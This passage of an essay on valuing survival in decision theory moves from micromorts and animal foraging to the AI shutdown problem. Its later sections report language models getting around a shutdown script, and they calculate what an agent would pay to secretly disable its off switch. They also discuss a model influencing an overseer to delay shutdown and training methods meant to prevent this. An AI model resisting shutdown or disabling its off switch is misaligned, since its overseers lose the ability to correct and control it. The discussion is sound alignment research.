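*The Wumpus World Environment*, an older version in the programming language Lisp, keeps the reward of 1,000 for the gold but sets the penalty for death at 10,000. This lowers the break-even risk of death from 50% to about 9%. Suppose the only way to the gold crosses a square that has a 20% chance of containing a pit, the rate this program uses. The agent goes ahead if the penalty is 1,000, since the expected score is 600, but turns back if the penalty is 10,000, since the expected score is then −1,200.

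Either penalty can be reasonable in a game, because the player can start again after dying. But the 1,000-point penalty would lead a one-of-a-kind robot to take far too many risks with its survival.

### Survival first

Lexical priority works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Nakamura defines it as a ranking by the first measure on which two options differ. Blume et al., in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, describe how to apply it to gambles: the agent calculates a separate expected utility for each level of the ranking and compares the resulting lists in order. For the trading agent, the lists look like this:

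| Action | Probability of survival | Expected score for health and wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 450 |
| Trip with a 2% risk of death | 0.98 | 514.5 |
| Trip with no risk | 1 | 525 |

The agent rests because its chance of survival is 1 at home and 0.98 on the dangerous trip. It would still rest if the risk were one in a billion, or if the trip paid a million coins. It travels only when the trip is at least as safe as staying at home.

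This ranking violates the continuity axiom, which plays the same role as the Archimedean axiom. As Poole and Mackworth state it, if an agent prefers outcome $o_1$ to $o_2$ and $o_2$ to $o_3$, there must be some probability $p$ for which it is indifferent between

$$o_2 \quad\text{and}\quad [\,p : o_1,\; 1-p : o_3\,]$$

where the brackets describe a gamble that gives $o_1$ with probability $p$ and $o_3$ otherwise. The original trading agent is indifferent between resting and a trip that it has about a 95.1% chance of surviving. A survival-first agent has no such point. It prefers the trip if survival is certain and prefers resting at every lower probability.

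The missing indifference point matters because Poole and Mackworth use it to prove that a utility function exists. They assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any other outcome is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If death is the worst outcome and a safe return is the best, no number works for resting. A utility below 1 would make some gamble with a chance of death better than resting, but the agent prefers resting to every such gamble. A utility of 1 would make resting as good as a safe return, but the agent prefers a safe return.

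The usual argument for continuity is Wahde's point about driving, which applies equally to crossing a busy road to buy a newspaper. Most people would still cross after someone told them how large the risk was, so a defender of lexical priority can't explain all these choices by saying that people don't think about the risk, though that is probably true of many crossings.

One could also accept continuity for ordinary gains and losses but reject it for catastrophes. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson argues that a person can't rationally do this if they aim to maximise something continuous, such as lifetime income. He assumes that the person's preferences satisfy a weak principle about trade-offs and are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

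A series of small swaps can lead an agent from accepting a minor health risk to accepting a tiny risk of death. Suppose the trading agent will accept a 1% chance of having 59 health instead of 60 in return for a coin. Suppose it will also accept a result that is one point worse if that result is ten times less likely, so it will swap the 1% chance of 59 health for a 0.1% chance of 58. After 59 such swaps, it accepts a 1 in $10^{61}$ chance of having no health, and therefore of dying, for one coin.

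A survival-first agent has to refuse one of these swaps, presumably the last one, where health drops from 1 to 0. It could justify the refusal by holding that death differs in kind from a loss of health. Its aim would then not be continuous, and Stefánsson's argument would not apply.

Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory, including continuity, with arguments like the one about the dealer who bought and resold the trading agent's health. A similar argument applies to a survival-first agent, which would give up all its money to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death. It would almost certainly have survived anyway, and would just be poorer. But the payment slightly raises its chance of survival, so a person who really puts survival first has no reason to regret it.

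A theory of choice is possible without continuity. Nakamura credits Hausner (1954) with first extending expected utility theory by replacing the single utility number with an ordered list. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives such lists more simply. It sorts the gaps between better and worse options into classes, and these classes form the levels of the hierarchy. For a survival-first agent, the gap between life and death belongs to a higher class than the gap between 100 and 250 coins.

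*Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* describes another approach, using number systems that extend the real numbers. Suppose the survival weight is $\omega$, a number larger than every real number. Resting then scores $\omega + 450$, and the trip with a 2% risk scores $0.98\,\omega + 514.5$. The trip scores $0.02\,\omega - 64.5$ lower, and that gap is still larger than any real number, so no quantity of coins can close it. The agent can add and average these utilities as usual, and it makes the same choices as one that compares lists.

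### When no action is perfectly safe

A survival-first agent never has a completely safe option, since the roof could fall in even while it rests. Suppose resting carries a 1 in a million risk of death per day and a trip carries a risk of 1.001 in a million. The agent then stays at home every day, whatever the trip pays. If the trip were safer by the same margin, the agent would travel every day, even if it earned nothing.

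Such an agent will still eat, see a doctor, and earn coins if it needs them for food or medicine, but only because these actions lower its risk of death. Health and wealth affect its choices for their own sake only when two actions have exactly the same risk, which almost never happens when the estimates have many decimal places.

*VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, suggests a way to let the lower goals influence more decisions. It interprets the theory as describing only an agent's strongest preferences in a given context. On this reading, an agent is indifferent between two options when it cares too little about the difference to give up any chance of the important things. Coins might be the important thing in a context where nobody can die, but they can only break ties once death is a possible outcome. This works if a designer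 can separate the decisions that affect survival from those that don't, but nearly everything the trading agent does has some effect on its chance of dying.

The designer could instead tell the agent to ignore differences in risk below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. This can make its preferences go round in a circle:

| Option | Risk of death | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0.9 in 10,000 | 200 |
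| C | 1.8 in 10,000 | 300 |

B pays more than A, and C pays more than B. The difference in risk within each pair is below the threshold, so the agent prefers B to A and C to B. But the difference in risk between A and C is above the threshold, so it prefers A to C. These preferences are circular, and a dealer could exploit them.

Treating every risk of death below 1 in 10,000 as zero avoids the circle, but then the result depends on how the program divides up a journey. The agent refuses a journey with a risk of 1 in 5,000, yet accepts it if the program splits it into four stages with a risk of 1 in 20,000 each. An agent that takes a 1 in 20,000 risk 20,000 times has about a 63% chance of dying. A limit on the total risk over a longer period would avoid this problem and replace the survival weight.

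*Lexicographic probabilities and choice under uncertainty* offers a more careful way to treat some events as negligible. In its model, decision-makers regard certain events as infinitely less likely than others but still possible. They compare options on the likely events first and use the unlikely ones to break ties. If two roads pay the same and only one could have bandits, an agent that gives bandits a probability of zero is indifferent between the roads, while an agent with lexicographic beliefs takes the safe one. But the second agent takes the road that could have bandits if it pays even one coin more, so the risk of death now only breaks ties, as coins did before. The method also suits only risks that can be treated as infinitely small, which excludes a risk of 1 in 10,000.

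### An infinite value

Giving survival an infinite value may look like another way to put it first, but the arithmetic works differently. If being alive is worth $\infty$, the expected utility of an action with a probability $q$ of survival is

$$q \times \infty + \text{a finite amount} = \infty$$

for every $q$ above zero. Resting at home and walking down a road where the agent has a 99% chance of dying therefore have the same expected utility. If the program uses health and wealth to break ties, the agent may take the deadly road for the sake of 150 coins. The only action that scores lower is one that makes death certain, and even that can confuse a program, because standard computer arithmetic gives "not a number" for zero times infinity.

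If the designer assigns minus infinity to death instead, every action with any risk of death scores minus infinity. A perfectly safe action would score highest, but if no action is perfectly safe, they all tie again.

The table compares the agent's choice between resting without risk and taking the usual trip under each approach:

| Risk of death on the trip | Survival weight of 1,000,000 | Lexical priority | Infinite value of survival |
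|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Travels | Travels | Tie |
| 1 in 20,000 | Travels | Rests | Tie |
| 1 in 10,000 | Rests | Rests | Tie |
| 99% | Rests | Rests | Tie |

The number $\omega$ avoids these ties because 1% of $\omega$ is less than $\omega$, while 1% of $\infty$ is still $\infty$.

A person can call life infinitely valuable without accepting any of this. Howard and Matheson (1984) allow in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* that a life may be infinitely valuable in a moral sense, but hold that a person can still rationally accept an extra risk of death or pay to remove one.

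### A price for small risks

Economists put a finite price on a life by asking about small changes in the probability of death, because asking what someone would take for their life gives very inconsistent answers. *Life and Death Choices* imagines a person who hands over \$1,000 to save their life, and so values it at \$1,000 or more. Another person accepts certain death in return for \$10 billion to their estate, and so values their life at \$10 billion or less.

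Ronald Howard modeled this in a 1980 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint. He considered how much a person would have to be paid to take a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability $p$. The amount depends on how much they expect to consume each year, how long they expect to live, how they would trade one against the other, and how much financial risk they tolerate. In the model, the person uses the payment to buy an annuity, a fixed income for life.

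Howard's main example is a 25-year-old man who expects to consume \$20,000 a year. To him, a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is worth taking if he is paid more than \$243. This minimum payment rises in proportion to the risk as long as the risk is small, so the man acts as if his life were worth \$2.43 million. Howard calls a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort, which makes the man's price \$2.43 per micromort. Howard considers a constant price valid up to about 1,000 micromorts, or a risk of 1 in 1,000.

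Micromorts make different dangers easy to compare. Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk* puts running a marathon at seven micromorts, and Plus Magazine puts a general anaesthetic at ten. In Howard's example, the man faces 270 micromorts a year from motor accidents, so he would pay \$656 a year to remove that danger but would be unwise to pay \$1,000.

Howard also uses the price to decide which risks imposed by one person on another are small enough to ignore. He multiplies the probability of death by the victim's own price. If the result is below about a hundred-thousandth of the average annual income, the law should treat the risk as trivial. If it is above about a thousandth, a court could forbid the activity. Between the two, the person responsible would need insurance. These thresholds are little help to someone who gives survival lexical priority, because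 the calculation assumes a finite price for survival.

*A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* (2022) takes a similar approach with a utility function for health and income, so it can price the risk of illness as well as death.

A designer can use the same method to choose a survival weight. Suppose the trading agent should be willing to pay one coin to avoid 100 micromorts when it has 60 health and 100 coins. Death must then lower its utility by 10,000. Losing its health and coins accounts for 400 of this, so the survival weight should be 9,600. The break-even risk for the usual trip becomes 75/10,125, or about 0.74%. The designer still has to decide what the agent's life ought to be worth, but a price for a small risk is easier to judge than a weight like 1,000 or 1,000,000.

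### The value of a statistical life

Governments use such prices to decide how much to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines the value of a statistical life as the total amount people would pay for safety improvements that reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If each of 10,000 people would pay \$1,000 to lower their own risk by 1 in 10,000, the total is \$10 million and one fewer person is expected to die. The name has caused misunderstanding, since the figure measures what people would pay to reduce risk, not what any particular person's life is worth.

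In the 1960s and 1970s, officials valued a lost life at the victim's expected earnings, which were widely thought to understate the loss. For Howard's 25-year-old, an annuity equal to his yearly consumption would cost \$363,000, less than a sixth of the value he places on his life when he faces small risks.

Most of the evidence now comes from wages. If two jobs are otherwise alike, but one has a 1 in 10,000 higher risk of death each year and pays \$1,420 more a year, the implied value of a statistical life is \$14.2 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers have to separate the effect of risk from other influences on pay. Workers may also misjudge the dangers. Surveys can describe the risks exactly, but the choices are imaginary, and the amounts people give often don't rise in proportion to the risk.

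For its 2013 estimate, the US Department of Transportation identified 15 wage studies based on a complete count of fatal injuries at work. It averaged nine of them and arrived at \$9.1 million. The studies it left out included two with results it considered implausibly high, \$21.7 million and \$36.2 million. Including both would have raised the average to about \$12.7 million, so the official figure depends partly on judgements about which studies to trust.

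The US Department of Transportation has since updated the figure for rising prices and incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, puts it at \$14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. That is \$14.20 per micromort, which values the risk of running a marathon at about \$99.

### Where a single price fails

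The trading agent's usual trip carries a risk of 20,000 micromorts, twenty times the limit Howard suggests for using a constant price per micromort. The US Department of Transportation likewise warns that payment stops being proportional to risk once it takes up a substantial part of a person's income. For example, somebody who would pay \$1,000 to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 can't pay \$5 million to avoid a risk of one half.

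*The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities* concludes that there is no unique value per life saved, because the amount people will pay depends on their initial risk as well as on the size of the reduction. The original trading agent behaves this way even though its weights never change. It will pay 14 coins to reduce its risk of death from 1% to zero, but about 27 to reduce it from 50% to 49%, because at the higher risk it is more likely to die and lose the coins anyway.

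The price also rises with wealth. In Howard's model it is proportional to yearly consumption if tolerance for financial risk rises in the same proportion, and it is about \$3.65 million for a man who consumes \$30,000 a year. The US Department of Transportation cites one estimate from real incomes that matches this, with the value of a statistical life rising by about 1% for each 1% rise in income, and another in which it rises by only 0.5% to 0.6%.

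The difference matters when governments borrow figures from abroad. *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life* proposes that countries without their own reliable data start from a US value of \$9.6 million and adjust it for income. For a country with a quarter of US income, the higher estimate gives \$2.4 million and the midpoint of the lower one gives about \$4.5 million.

The US Department of Transportation applies the same value to everyone, regardless of age or income. This is a policy decision about how to treat citizens, and someone choosing a job or a car has no reason to use the national average.

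Howard also compares the black pill with a white pill that removes a risk of death a person already faces. For small risks, a person would demand about as much to take the black pill as they would pay for the white one. As death becomes certain, the man in his example will pay no more than \$363,000 for the white pill, because that is all he has to give. But he won't take the black pill at any price once the risk is above 10.3%, which rules out Russian roulette, where the risk is 1 in 6. A person can therefore consistently refuse any sum for their life while having only a limited amount to spend on saving it.

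In Howard's model, this refusal comes from the limited usefulness of money, not from lexical priority or an infinite value on survival. On his scale, immediate death has a utility of −1, the man's present prospects −0.103, and unlimited wealth 0. If the pill kills him with probability $p$, taking it has an expected utility of $-p$ even when the payment is unlimited, which is worse than his present prospects whenever $p$ is above 0.103.

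The original trading agent has no such limit because its utility is linear in coins. It would take a trip with a 99% risk of death for about 143,600 coins. The designer can prevent this without touching the survival weight of 1,000, by replacing $W$ in the utility function with

$$\frac{1{,}000\,W}{W + 1{,}000}$$

which rises with wealth but never reaches 1,000. At 60 health and 100 coins, the agent still takes the usual trip at a 2% risk, since its break-even risk is about 2.3%. But no number of coins will now persuade it to take a trip with a risk above about 37%.

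## Survival as a means to the agent's other goals

A designer can also leave out the survival weight. A dead agent can't earn anything, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to stay alive even if it cares only about coins. It can work out how strong that reason is from the coins it expects to earn if it survives.

Suppose an agent sends each day's coins to its owner, so that dying doesn't cost it anything it has already earned. It earns $r$ coins a day and dies each night with probability $p$. It also prefers coins sooner, and values one coin tomorrow as much as $\gamma$ coins today, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Let $V$ be the value of being alive in the morning. The agent earns $r$ during the day, survives the night with probability $1-p$, and then wakes up in the same position as before:

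$$V = r + \gamma(1-p)V$$

Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

With 10 coins a day, a discount factor of 0.99 and a daily death risk of 0.1%, the denominator is 0.01099 and being alive is worth about 910 coins. The other rows of the table change one number at a time:

| Coins per day | Discount factor | Daily death risk | Value of being alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 910 |
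| 20 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 1,820 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1% | 503 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 5,003 |

Removing the danger adds only 90 coins, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gives little weight to the distant future. Raising the discount factor has a much larger effect.

This value determines which risks the agent takes. Suppose that before the day's work the agent can make an extra trip, which pays 150 coins if it returns. If the trip kills it with probability $q$, going is worth $(1-q)(150+V)$ and staying is worth $V$, so the break-even risk is $150/(150+V)$. That is about 14% for an agent that earns 10 coins a day and 7.6% for one that earns 20. The agent that earns more accepts less risk, although neither agent's utility function has a term for survival.

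### Counting the same future twice

Suppose the designer now adds a fixed bonus of 1,000 for surviving the trip. The break-even risk falls to 7.3% at 10 coins a day and 5.1% at 20. If the designer chose the bonus to represent the earnings the agent would lose by dying, the agent counts those earnings twice.

The bonus also stays the same when the agent's prospects change. If the agent's earnings fall to one coin a day, its life is worth only 91 coins to it, and it should accept up to a 62% risk of death for 150 coins. With the bonus, it refuses any risk above 12%.

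Adding the bonus to every day's score is an easy and much larger mistake. An agent that adds up its scores over time then gets 1,000 for each day it lives, or about 91,000 in total. Doubling its income from 10 to 20 coins now raises the value of being alive by only 1%. A weight of 1,000 that suits an agent judging one trip at a time therefore dominates the total score of an agent that plans.

A separate term for survival is still right if someone values survival for itself. A person may want to go on living whether or not they achieve anything, and their utility function should include that. Similarly, an owner who would have to pay 3,000 coins to replace a dead agent should add that cost to the utility function, because the agent's lost earnings don't include it.

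An agent may also need a survival term because it doesn't look far enough ahead. If it plans for $n$ days, it sees only

$$V_n = r\,\frac{1-[\gamma(1-p)]^n}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

An agent that plans ten days ahead and earns 10 coins a day values survival at 95 coins instead of 910. The designer can correct this by crediting the agent with 910 coins if it is alive on the eleventh morning. Discounted for the delay and the risk of dying first, that credit is worth 815 coins today, which is the amount the plan leaves out. Shannon's chess formula served the same purpose by estimating the value of positions that the machine couldn't search beyond.

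The original trading agent looks only one trip ahead, so its survival weight of 1,000 can be read as a rough estimate of the value of everything that comes later. On this reading the weight is reasonable, but the designer should raise it when the agent's prospects improve and lower it when they get worse.

### Food and danger in one currency

Biologists have made this idea precise for animals, which have to trade off food against danger. In the early 1980s David McFarland and Alasdair Houston described an animal's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each need. Each point has a penalty, which rises ever more steeply towards the boundary where the animal dies. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* similarly uses a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a set point. The shape of such a curve doesn't determine how much hunger is as bad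 as a given risk of being eaten.

McNamara and Houston proposed what they called a common currency for choices between food and safety. According to *Modelling and interpreting fish bioenergetics*, an animal's fitness is roughly the resources it can put into reproduction multiplied by its chance of surviving to reproduce. Food and safety therefore both matter through their effect on future offspring.

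Reproductive value measures an animal's prospects and is proportional to the number of descendants it can expect in the distant future. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty* gives the example of a small worm about to lay 20 eggs. She is worth at least 20 times as much as a single egg, though she was an egg herself a few days earlier. Her value rose as she survived the dangers of growing up.

To get an exchange rate, let $V(x)$ be the reproductive value of an animal with energy reserves $x$. A small meal that adds $e$ to its reserves is worth $V'(x)\,e$, where $V'(x)$ is how fast its value rises with its reserves. A small risk $\mu$ of death costs $\mu V(x)$. The two balance when

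$$\frac{\mu}{e} = \frac{V'(x)}{V(x)}$$

The right-hand side is how much risk the animal should accept per unit of food. In this invented example, one meal has very different effects on two animals:

| Reserves | Expected offspring without the meal | With the meal | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 5 | 20% |
| High | 8 | 8.2 | 2.4% |

A fixed weight on food and another on safety could match only one of these rows.

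*Fatness and fitness* models an animal that starves when its reserves reach zero. At each step it can forage or rest, and foraging finds more food but exposes it to more predators. Its only aim is to minimise its rate of death, yet it must accept danger when its reserves are low. Suppose a bird will starve tonight unless it finds food, and a foraging trip has an 80% chance of finding enough and a 2% chance of ending with the bird killed by a hawk. The trip gives it a 78% chance of surviving the night, compared with zero if it rests. If the bird already has enough reserves for the night, the same trip lowers its chance of survival from 100% to 98%.

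*An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* models an animal whose goal is reproduction, and gives survival no value of its own. Activities such as courting contribute directly to reproductive success, but foraging does not. The animal still forages because food lets it live longer and court more later.

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and $V$ becomes $r/p$. If $r$ is an animal's net energy gain and $p$ its risk of death, this is the ratio in Gilliam's rule, which *Dining in danger* uses to predict how fish respond to predators. Suppose one place offers 4 units of food a day at a death risk of 0.1%, and another offers 10 at 0.5%. The ratios are 4,000 and 2,000, so the fish should choose the safer place. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, the values are 364 and 669, and the fish should choose the more dangerous place. Discounting gives less weight to the future food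 it would lose by dying.

The ratio ranks places wrongly when the fish loses energy everywhere. A net loss of one unit a day gives −1,000 at a death risk of 0.1% and −100 at 1%, so the more dangerous place would score higher. *Dining in danger* therefore ignores predation in this case and has the fish do whatever delays starvation longest.

### Protecting what has been gained

The biologist Colin Clark called one consequence of these models the asset-protection principle. Reinhardt (2002) explains in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon* that, under this principle, animals should become more cautious as they build up assets that will help them reproduce, such as body mass, and should generally accept more danger later in the feeding season.

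Suppose the number of offspring an animal will have is proportional to its reserves at the end of the season. Early on, it has 20 units and expects to gain 80 more, so it would lose 100 by dying. It should then accept a risk of death of up to 5/105, or 4.8%, for a meal of 5 units. At the end of the season, an animal with 20 units that expects no more gains should accept up to 5/25, or 20%, for the same meal. If it has 60 units by then, its limit is 5/65, or 7.7%.

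In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, Poon and Crampton (2026) tested the idea on the sand knifefish, a small Amazonian fish that buries itself in sand by day and hunts invertebrates at night. Moonlight helps herons and other predators see the fish, which gives up about a quarter of its feeding time to avoid bright conditions. It lives for up to two years and breeds in only one season, at the end of its life. A thin adult therefore has little time to recover before breeding, so Poon and Crampton expected thin adults to take more risks than well-fed ones. They expected a smaller difference among juveniles, which have more time to recover and face little danger of dying young.

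Researchers caught 292 wild fish in Peru, 59 of them on moonlit nights, and measured how full each fish's stomach was and its body condition, meaning its weight for its length. On moonlit nights, 31 of the 59 stomachs were empty, and the fish that had eaten tended to be thin. On dark nights, body condition made no detectable difference to how much the fish had eaten.

The laboratory part of the study used 23 adults and 21 juveniles in separate tanks under artificial moonlight. Poon and Crampton gave about half the fish as much food as they could eat and the others a fifth of that amount. A knifefish emits electric pulses, which speed up when it leaves the sand, so the researchers could time how long each fish was out. For adults on full-moon nights at the end of the experiment, their model predicted the following:

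| Weight for length | Time out of the sand per night |
|---|---|
| Above the wild average | Little or none |
| 19% below | 26 minutes |
| 33.5% below | 57 minutes |

On moonless nights, thin and heavy adults were active for similar lengths of time. Body condition had no detectable effect on juveniles under either moon. In a second test, the researchers gradually raised the light from darkness to full-moon level. Thinner adults stayed out in brighter light than heavier ones before hiding, while most juveniles didn't hide at all.

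Every fish got the smaller ration before a night of measurement, so a difference in that day's food doesn't explain the results. The comparison between ages is less certain, because the adults had been on their diets for five months and the juveniles for two. An earlier analysis of many species found that body condition usually affects juveniles more than adults, which Poon and Crampton attribute to differences in life history. They didn't measure deaths or offspring, so their results support the direction of the theory but don't show whether 57 minutes is the right amount of risk for a starving fish.

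Evidence from other animals is mixed. Green turtles in poor condition choose richer but more dangerous feeding areas, according to a study cited in *State-dependent behavior and alternative behavioral strategies in brown trout*. But *Beaked whales and state-dependent decision-making* did not find that thinner whales put feeding ahead of safety. If anything, they were more cautious, though that pattern depended on a single animal.

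Like a hungry animal, the trading agent accepts more danger at 10 health than at 60, but for a bad reason. The animal takes a risk for food that will help it survive, while the agent's trip earns coins and worsens its health. An agent that plans ahead can tell these cases apart if it knows how health affects its chance of dying. Suppose its daily death risk is 0.1% when it is well and 5% when it is sick, and it earns 10 coins a day either way. Its life is worth 910 coins if it is well and 168 if it stays sick, so a cure is worth 742 coins to it. When sick, it would accept an operation that cured it even at an 81% risk of death, but it would refuse the same operation when well. The agent therefore needs no separate weight on health either, unless someone values its health as an end in itself.

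### Reasons to avoid being switched off

The formula for $V$ also holds if $r$ is the number of letters an agent sorts or cups of tea it makes in a day. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used this kind of reasoning to argue that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if nobody had given it a desire to survive.

Suppose the only danger to the coin-earning agent is a 0.1% chance each day that its owner switches it off for good. Secretly disabling the switch would raise the value of being on from 910 to 1,000 coins, so the agent would pay up to 90 coins to do it. With a bonus of 1,000 for each day alive, it would pay about 9,100. A designer who adds the bonus to keep the agent off dangerous roads therefore also gives it a hundred times as much reason to resist its owner. Counting a switched-off agent as alive removes the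 extra 9,000 or so, but the agent would still pay up to 90 coins to disable the switch.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to survive. In a simple case, an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and then choose one of three other final states. If someone ranks the four states at random, being off comes first a quarter of the time. With 99 other states, it comes first 1% of the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. Designers don't choose goals at random, and they can train an agent specifically to accept being switched off.

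Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes the related objection that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes, so its behaviour depends on how it weighs them. This is right, but a fixed weight on obedience may not be enough to stop the agent from disabling its off switch. If the coin-earning agent gets a 200-point penalty for disobedience when it disables the switch, it will leave the switch alone at 10 coins a day, because it would gain only 90 points. Once it earns more than about 22 coins a day, the gain exceeds 200 points and it disables the switch.

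Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply.

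Completing a task is the kind of motive Omohundro described, so the first result fits his argument. But the effect of clearer instructions suggests much of the resistance came from confusion about what the user wanted most. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, so it provides little evidence about what a model would do if continuing a task would cause a catastrophe.

### No preference between long and short lives

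In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that trying to prevent agents from resisting shutdown by limiting their abilities would make them less useful, because they also need web access, tools and robot limbs for useful work. He looks instead for preferences that would give a capable agent no reason to resist.

The obvious method is to reward the agent for being switched off, but the reward has to match what the agent would gain by staying on. Suppose the coin-earning agent gets a fixed 910 points for shutdown, exactly what its life is worth. If its income then doubles, it will try to prevent the shutdown, and if its income halves, it will try to cause it. Thornley proved more generally that, under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen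 if nobody presses it, and will try to press the button itself whenever it prefers the alternative.

Thorstad points out that a request to shut down can change what the agent prefers. Suppose the agent cares about harm to people, and takes the request as evidence of a 5% chance that carrying on will do harm equivalent to 50,000 coins. The expected loss is 2,500 coins, far more than the 910 its life is worth, so it should accept. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also treats shutdown as a problem of helping a person, and requires that blocking a wanted shutdown always be a worse choice for the machine. Thorstad's solution depends on the agent caring about the harm and trusting the person who makes the request. It doesn't protect people if the agent's goals are badly wrong, which is when they would most need to shut it down.

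Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent with preferences only between lives of the same length. It prefers a two-day life with 4 coins to a two-day life with 3, but has no preference between either of these and a five-day life with 8 coins. This is different from valuing them equally, because an agent that valued the 3-coin short life as much as the long one would have to prefer the 4-coin short life to the long one. Thornley's agent has a gap in its preferences, so adding a coin to the short life doesn't make the agent prefer it to the long one. When it must choose between the two lengths, it picks one at random and then takes the best life of that length.

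In the real world, actions usually change the probabilities of long and short lives. Thornley shows that, under further conditions, his agent ranks such actions by

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the utility it expects from action $X$ if its life has length $l$. The probability of each length doesn't appear. Suppose the agent can pay one coin to make a long life more likely:

| | Coins in a short life | Coins in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected coins | Thornley's sum |
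|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not pay | 3 | 8 | 50% | 5.5 | 11 |
| Pays | 2 | 7 | 90% | 6.5 | 9 |

An agent that maximises expected coins pays, but Thornley's agent refuses, acting as if it had no influence over when its life ends. It would still give up one coin in a short life to gain two in a long one, so it can plan ahead and invest.

Thornley and colleagues train this behaviour by making an agent play the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns the reward

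$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a number below 1, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen a life of the same length, $k$ is how many lengths are available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a life of that length. Suppose there are two lengths and $\lambda$ is 0.9. If the agent has chosen the short life seven times and the long one three times in ten runs, the reward for another short life is multiplied by 0.81 and the reward for a long one by 1.23. Since the agent can't remember which length it needs, the best it can do is choose each with a probability of one half. Dividing by $m$ ensures that a long life earns no more reward just because it offers more coins.

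### Tests of the proposal

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tested this reward on simple agents that moved around a grid and collected coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 such grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. The agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how evenly they chose between long and short lives. They collected about three-quarters of the coins available in lives of the chosen length. Depending on the training method, this was 11% or 18% more than agents trained only to collect coins.

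A later account on LessWrong, *Towards shutdownable agents*, extends the tests to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to choose between written descriptions of actions. In some questions, they could pay a cost to make a later shutdown more likely, and paying always raised their expected score:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
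| Average probability of choosing the longer life | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The training included no questions about giving something up for a better chance of a longer life, so the models had generalised from simpler choices. But the trained Qwen model still chose to do this with an average probability of about 30%, when the theory requires zero. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score in lives of every length. It may have learned to avoid the subject of shutdown instead of learning the preferences Thornley wanted. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to delay shutdown 91% of the time before training and 47% of the time after.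 None of these models could have prevented a real shutdown.

Thorstad's main criticism is the loss of performance. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button to delay shutdown and collect one worth 4. An agent that chooses the shorter life half the time and the longer life half the time averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100, yet the first agent would still get a perfect score for usefulness, because usefulness is measured only against the best possible result for a life of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference, and chose their measure because an agent that always takes the longer life may also resist shutdown.

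The same trade-off would affect a robot in a dangerous place. It would still avoid injuries that reduced how much it could collect in a life of a given length, but it wouldn't pay any coins for a guard who only made a longer life more likely. A knifefish with these preferences would have no reason to give up food to hide from moonlight. The robot's owner would have to protect it in other ways, such as by keeping it off dangerous roads.

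The agent might also build other agents that do resist shutdown. In a comment on *Towards shutdownable agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that the agent's preferences don't rule this out, but replies that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference and that a capable agent with different preferences would be difficult to make. The original also wouldn't give up anything to hide its work in order to live longer, so people would have a better chance of noticing in time.

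## Good compromises that no fixed weights select

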